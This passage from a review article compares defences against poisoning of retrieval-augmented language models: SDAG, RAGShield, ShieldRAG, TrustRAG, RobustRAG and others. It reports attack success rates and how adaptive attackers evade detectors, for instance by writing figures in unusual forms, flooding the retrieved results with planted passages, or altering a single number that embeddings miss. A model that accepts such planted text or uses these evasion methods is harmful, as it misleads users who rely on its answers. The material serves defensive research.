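ProGRank's effect on clean questions was mixed. On HotpotQA, word overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.44 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Natural Questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 17.5% to 22.5%. ProGRank took 4.7 seconds per question, compared with 0.9 for GRADA, another reranker. GRADA let 5.5% of attacks through on Natural Questions but produced more correct answers under attack, 57% compared with ProGRank's 38%.

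These tests gave each question only 50 clean passages, so they don't show how well the method would work on a corpus of millions. Yin and colleagues suggest applying it to a shortlist from an ordinary search. They also tested the version of PoisonedRAG that tunes its wording to the retriever. Yin and colleagues don't assume that every poisoned passage is unstable, and a forged travel policy in plain English might match the hotel question as naturally as the real one.

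### Keeping documents apart inside the model

A language model uses a process called attention to represent each word partly from the words before it. A forged page that comes before the genuine policy in the prompt can therefore affect how the model represents the policy. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* presents SDAG, a defence that blocks this influence by letting words in a document draw only on earlier words in the same document and on the operator's instructions. The question and the answer can still draw on every document, so the model can combine facts from several.

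The table shows results on Natural Questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell gives attack success, then the share of attacked questions answered correctly. RAGDefender filters out documents partly because they resemble one another.

| Planted documents | No defence | SDAG | RAGDefender | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41%, 33% | 17%, 37% | 33%, 28% | 17%, 31% |
| 2 of 5 | 52%, 25% | 39%, 23% | 19%, 35% | 16%, 31% |
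| 3 of 10 | 55%, 20% | 43%, 20% | 20%, 38% | 14%, 34% |

SDAG did best against one planted document, and RAGDefender did best against several. RAGDefender filters by similarity, and a single planted document has no near-copies for it to find. SDAG stops planted documents from affecting how the model reads the honest ones, but when there are two, the answer can still draw on both. Using both defences gave the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, but never the highest accuracy.

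SDAG made answers to clean questions less accurate, but briefly fine-tuning the model restored the lost accuracy. It also requires control over the model's internal attention, so a company that rents a model through an online service can't add it.

The researchers also varied how closely the planted document resembled the honest ones. Against SDAG, attacks succeeded 23% of the time with the most similar document available and 15% with the least similar. A planted document is therefore harder to stop when it resembles the honest ones, and a copy of the genuine page with one figure changed would be almost identical to the original.

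### A single changed number

Patil found that such a change barely affects an embedding. Embeddings are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. Raising a tax deduction by $50,000 left the similarity at 0.9998. Patil tested two embedding models on 174 pairs of passages that differed in one number, by $1 to $50,000. A detector that flags a drop of 0.05 or 0.08 would have caught none of the pairs. With a threshold of 0.02, it would have caught one pair with one model and three with the other, but would presumably also have flagged many harmless rewordings.

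The size of the change made no difference. With one model, average similarity was 0.9989 both for changes under 1% and for changes over 100%. Embeddings mostly represent a passage's topic, and a travel policy with the wrong limit is still about hotel costs.

Patil also offers a proof. If an embedding is the average of the representations of n tokens, and the number takes up t of them, the embedding can change by at most

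(t ÷ n) × B

where B is the largest change in any one token's representation. For a two-token number in a 200-token passage, the limit is 1% of B. The proof assumes that the other 198 representations stay the same, but modern encoders build each one partly from its neighbours. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the proof.

This blind spot affects any defence that compares passages by overall meaning. The embedding could hardly move, and PRA-RAG's guarantee could still hold, while the model gave an employee a limit of £750. RobustRAG compares answers, so it could detect a conflict between £150 and £750, but only if enough other passages state the limit. Patil reports that attacks on numbers succeeded 88% of the time against RobustRAG. That figure comes from a reimplementation that treats RobustRAG as an embedding-based defence, so it may not apply to the original.

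The current version of RAGShield compares the figures themselves. It uses text patterns to extract each figure and what the figure refers to, such as the standard tax deduction for a single filer, and stores both in a registry. If a new document gives $15,500 and three others give $15,000, the system blocks the new passage and gives the model one with the agreed figure. It also keeps a calendar of when US agencies normally update their figures and flags changes at other times. The checks add about 8 milliseconds per question.

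RAGShield detected all 430 attacks in a test on five publications from the US tax authority, while a check based on embeddings missed 82%. But the test covered only figures that RAGShield could cross-check. Of the 199 kinds of figure in the registry, Patil made attacks only from the 86 that appeared in at least two passages, so a hotel limit that appears on only one page would not have been tested. Patil also built the registry from the unaltered documents.

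Attackers who knew about the patterns evaded them in 31% of 139 tests by writing figures in unusual forms. That average understates the risk, because three of the seven forms worked every time and an informed attacker would use only those. Patil argues that a model is less likely to repeat figures written this way, but did not measure this.

The test for false alarms was also easy. RAGShield raised none on 100 Wikipedia passages, but those passages contained no government figures for it to check. Last year's tax guide or a worked example with invented amounts would be a harder test, because both contain figures that legitimately differ from the current ones.

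### When the model already knows the answer

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, compared several defences on the same questions and included a condition that most studies leave out: the model answering with no documents at all. They planted up to five documents per question, drawn from three kinds of attack, and retrieved five for each. A second model judged the answers. These are the results for Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B:

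| Defence | Correct, nothing planted | Correct, one planted | Attack success, one planted | Correct, five planted | Attack success, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% | 22% | 30% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 56% | 50% | 15% | 29% | 58% |
| Astute RAG | 80% | 75% | 4% | 64% | 20% |
| TrustRAG | 76% | 78% | 3% | 68% | 13% |
| ShieldRAG | 87% | 84% | 3% | 77% | 5% |
| No retrieval | 81% | 81% | None possible | 81% | None possible |

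With five planted documents, the model answered fewer questions correctly under every defence than it did with retrieval switched off. Results were similar on the other two question sets. ShieldRAG, the best defence, scored 80% on MS-MARCO and 57% on HotpotQA, compared with 82% and 56% for the model alone.

TrustRAG, Astute RAG and ShieldRAG all compare the documents with what the model learned in training. That works well on these benchmarks because the training data covered most of the answers. It can't help with a company's hotel limit, which wasn't in that data. Tan and colleagues make the same objection to TrustRAG and Astute RAG. The results in the table therefore probably overstate how well these three defences would protect private documents.

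RobustRAG doesn't use the model's memory in this way, and it failed when planted documents dominated the results, as expected from its certificate. It also lost 23 points of accuracy on clean questions, although Xiang and colleagues found no loss in their own test. The studies used different models, questions and numbers of passages, any of which might explain the difference.

ShieldRAG gets a candidate answer from each document, then runs a second search for evidence about each candidate, excluding the documents that supplied the candidates. This should help when the attacker has planted only a few documents. Wei and colleagues never planted more than five per question, so an attacker with enough text to fill the results of both searches might do much better. Even with five, the second search returned at least one planted document for 58% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset.

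They did test an attacker who knew about one part of the defence, a filter that removes documents whose word overlap with the question is unusually high or low. With up to ten rewrites per question, this attacker raised the attack success rate on HotpotQA from 20% to 27% and reduced correct answers from 56% to 51%. The attacker didn't try to defeat the second search.

### What attack success rate hides

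A defence can also cause wrong answers. Dahal and Xiong count the attacks it prevents, P, and the ones that succeed only when it is on, J. The net benefit is

N = P − J

With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 undefended replies. TrustRAG removed it from 20 of those replies but introduced it into 20 that had been free of it, so the total was still 60. Counting only the prevented attacks would make it look as if TrustRAG had stopped a third of them.

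The net figure of zero was also misleading. The researchers read the 40 replies that had changed and confirmed 16 of the 20 cases in which TrustRAG appeared to prevent a successful attack, but only 6 of the 20 in which it appeared to introduce one. In the other 14, TrustRAG's reply mentioned the attacker's answer but questioned or rejected it. TrustRAG therefore helped, though less than the count of prevented attacks suggested.

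Simply telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the share of replies that endorsed the attacker's answer from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. The researchers don't explain why. An operator might well add such a warning without testing it, because it seems harmless.

Small errors in recording answers can also make a defence look better than it is. An early version of the experiment saved only the first line of each reply from KeywordAgg, an adaptation of RobustRAG. The attacker's answer appeared in 23 of 100 of these first lines on HotpotQA. When the researchers recovered the full replies, it appeared in 60, the same as with no defence.

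Some defences fail when the attacker plants more text. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that look for unevenness in the retrieval scores, such as one passage scoring far above the rest. With one planted passage per question, the detectors caught 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA. With five, they caught none of 96 because all the retrieved passages were planted and none stood out, so an attacker could evade the detectors without knowing about them.

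It is still unclear how much these defences worsen answers for ordinary users. On clean questions, the judging model failed to classify TrustRAG's answer as correct or incorrect in 147 of 200 cases on HotpotQA and 139 of 200 on Natural Questions, partly because the answers were long and hedged. These tests also used adapted versions of TrustRAG and RobustRAG, so the results may not apply to the originals.

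The choice of questions affects how strong an attack looks, even without a defence. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks and seven defences on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions. The attacks worked well on the standard sets but much less so on the expanded ones. A low success rate on an expanded set is therefore weak evidence for a defence unless the same attack succeeds without it. More complex systems, including agents and assistants that hold long conversations, remained vulnerable.

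Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, reviewed 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems and classified them by what each experiment measured. In the largest group, which covered resistance to manipulation and the tracing of answers to sources, at least 94% of studies reported an overall improvement. But most experiments across the review used general question sets and attackers who didn't adapt, so that figure may overstate how well the defences would do in harder tests. Liu and colleagues also found that studies of the same technique often measured different outcomes. Experiments on reranking fell into five or six of the review's seven categories, so saying that reranking "protects" a system could mean several unrelated things.

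Adaptive attackers can completely reverse a result, as they did with hybrid retrieval, which stopped every attack until the attacker took the keyword score into account. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate much less against ProGRank and ShieldRAG, but the people who built each defence also designed the attack on it, and they had less reason than an outsider to look for its weakest point. RobustRAG's certificate avoids this problem because it covers every possible text within its limits, including attacks that nobody has thought of. However, it covered only 38% of the questions on RealtimeQA.

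### Compared with an approved list

None of these studies compared RobustRAG, PRA-RAG, ProGRank or SDAG with a filter that admits only approved documents, on the same corpus and attacks. The nearest comparison is the building-regulations experiment, in which the origin filter reduced attack success more than either of the two content checks, one of which refused most questions. Neither content check belonged to the families described here. For insider attacks, the evidence favours checking content, since in the small test of RAGShield's first version, comparing the texts stopped attacks that checking signatures did not.

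The two approaches rely on different information, so their likely strengths can be set out case by case:

| Situation | Check on origin | Defence that reads the text |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider adds a forged page to a company's corpus | Excludes it, whatever it says | Works if honest pages outvote it or its wording looks unusual |
| Someone changes one figure on an approved page | A stored hash reveals the change | Embeddings miss it; cross-checking works if other pages give the figure |
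| Employee with approval rights publishes a false page | Admits it | May detect a conflict with other pages |
| False page appears on the open web | Has no approved list to use | Can work where many honest pages cover the subject |
| Only one genuine page covers the subject | Admits it | May discard it or let a forgery tie with it |

For a company's own documents, the evidence supports using an origin check first. It is fast, its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the forgery is, and it works even for facts that weren't in the model's training data. Its main drawback is that new documents have to be registered. Defences that read the text make more sense on the open web, where an approved list would exclude too much, and as a second check for important figures that insiders might alter.

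Using an origin filter first could also make a majority vote more reliable. Suppose ten retrieved passages include three planted ones, and the honest passages support the correct answer by four votes to one. The attacker can force a tie by adding three votes to the wrong answer. If the filter removes two of the planted passages, the correct answer is guaranteed to win. But the filter might also remove honest passages that nobody has registered. If it removed two of the four that support the correct answer, the honest lead would fall to one, and the remaining planted passage could force a tie again.

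How often each of these happens would depend on the corpus, and nobody has measured it. A useful test would need private documents whose contents the model couldn't know, some honest pages missing from the approved list, and attackers with and without approval rights. It would also need to record how many clean questions the model answered correctly under each defence, because a model can score well on the standard benchmarks by ignoring its documents.
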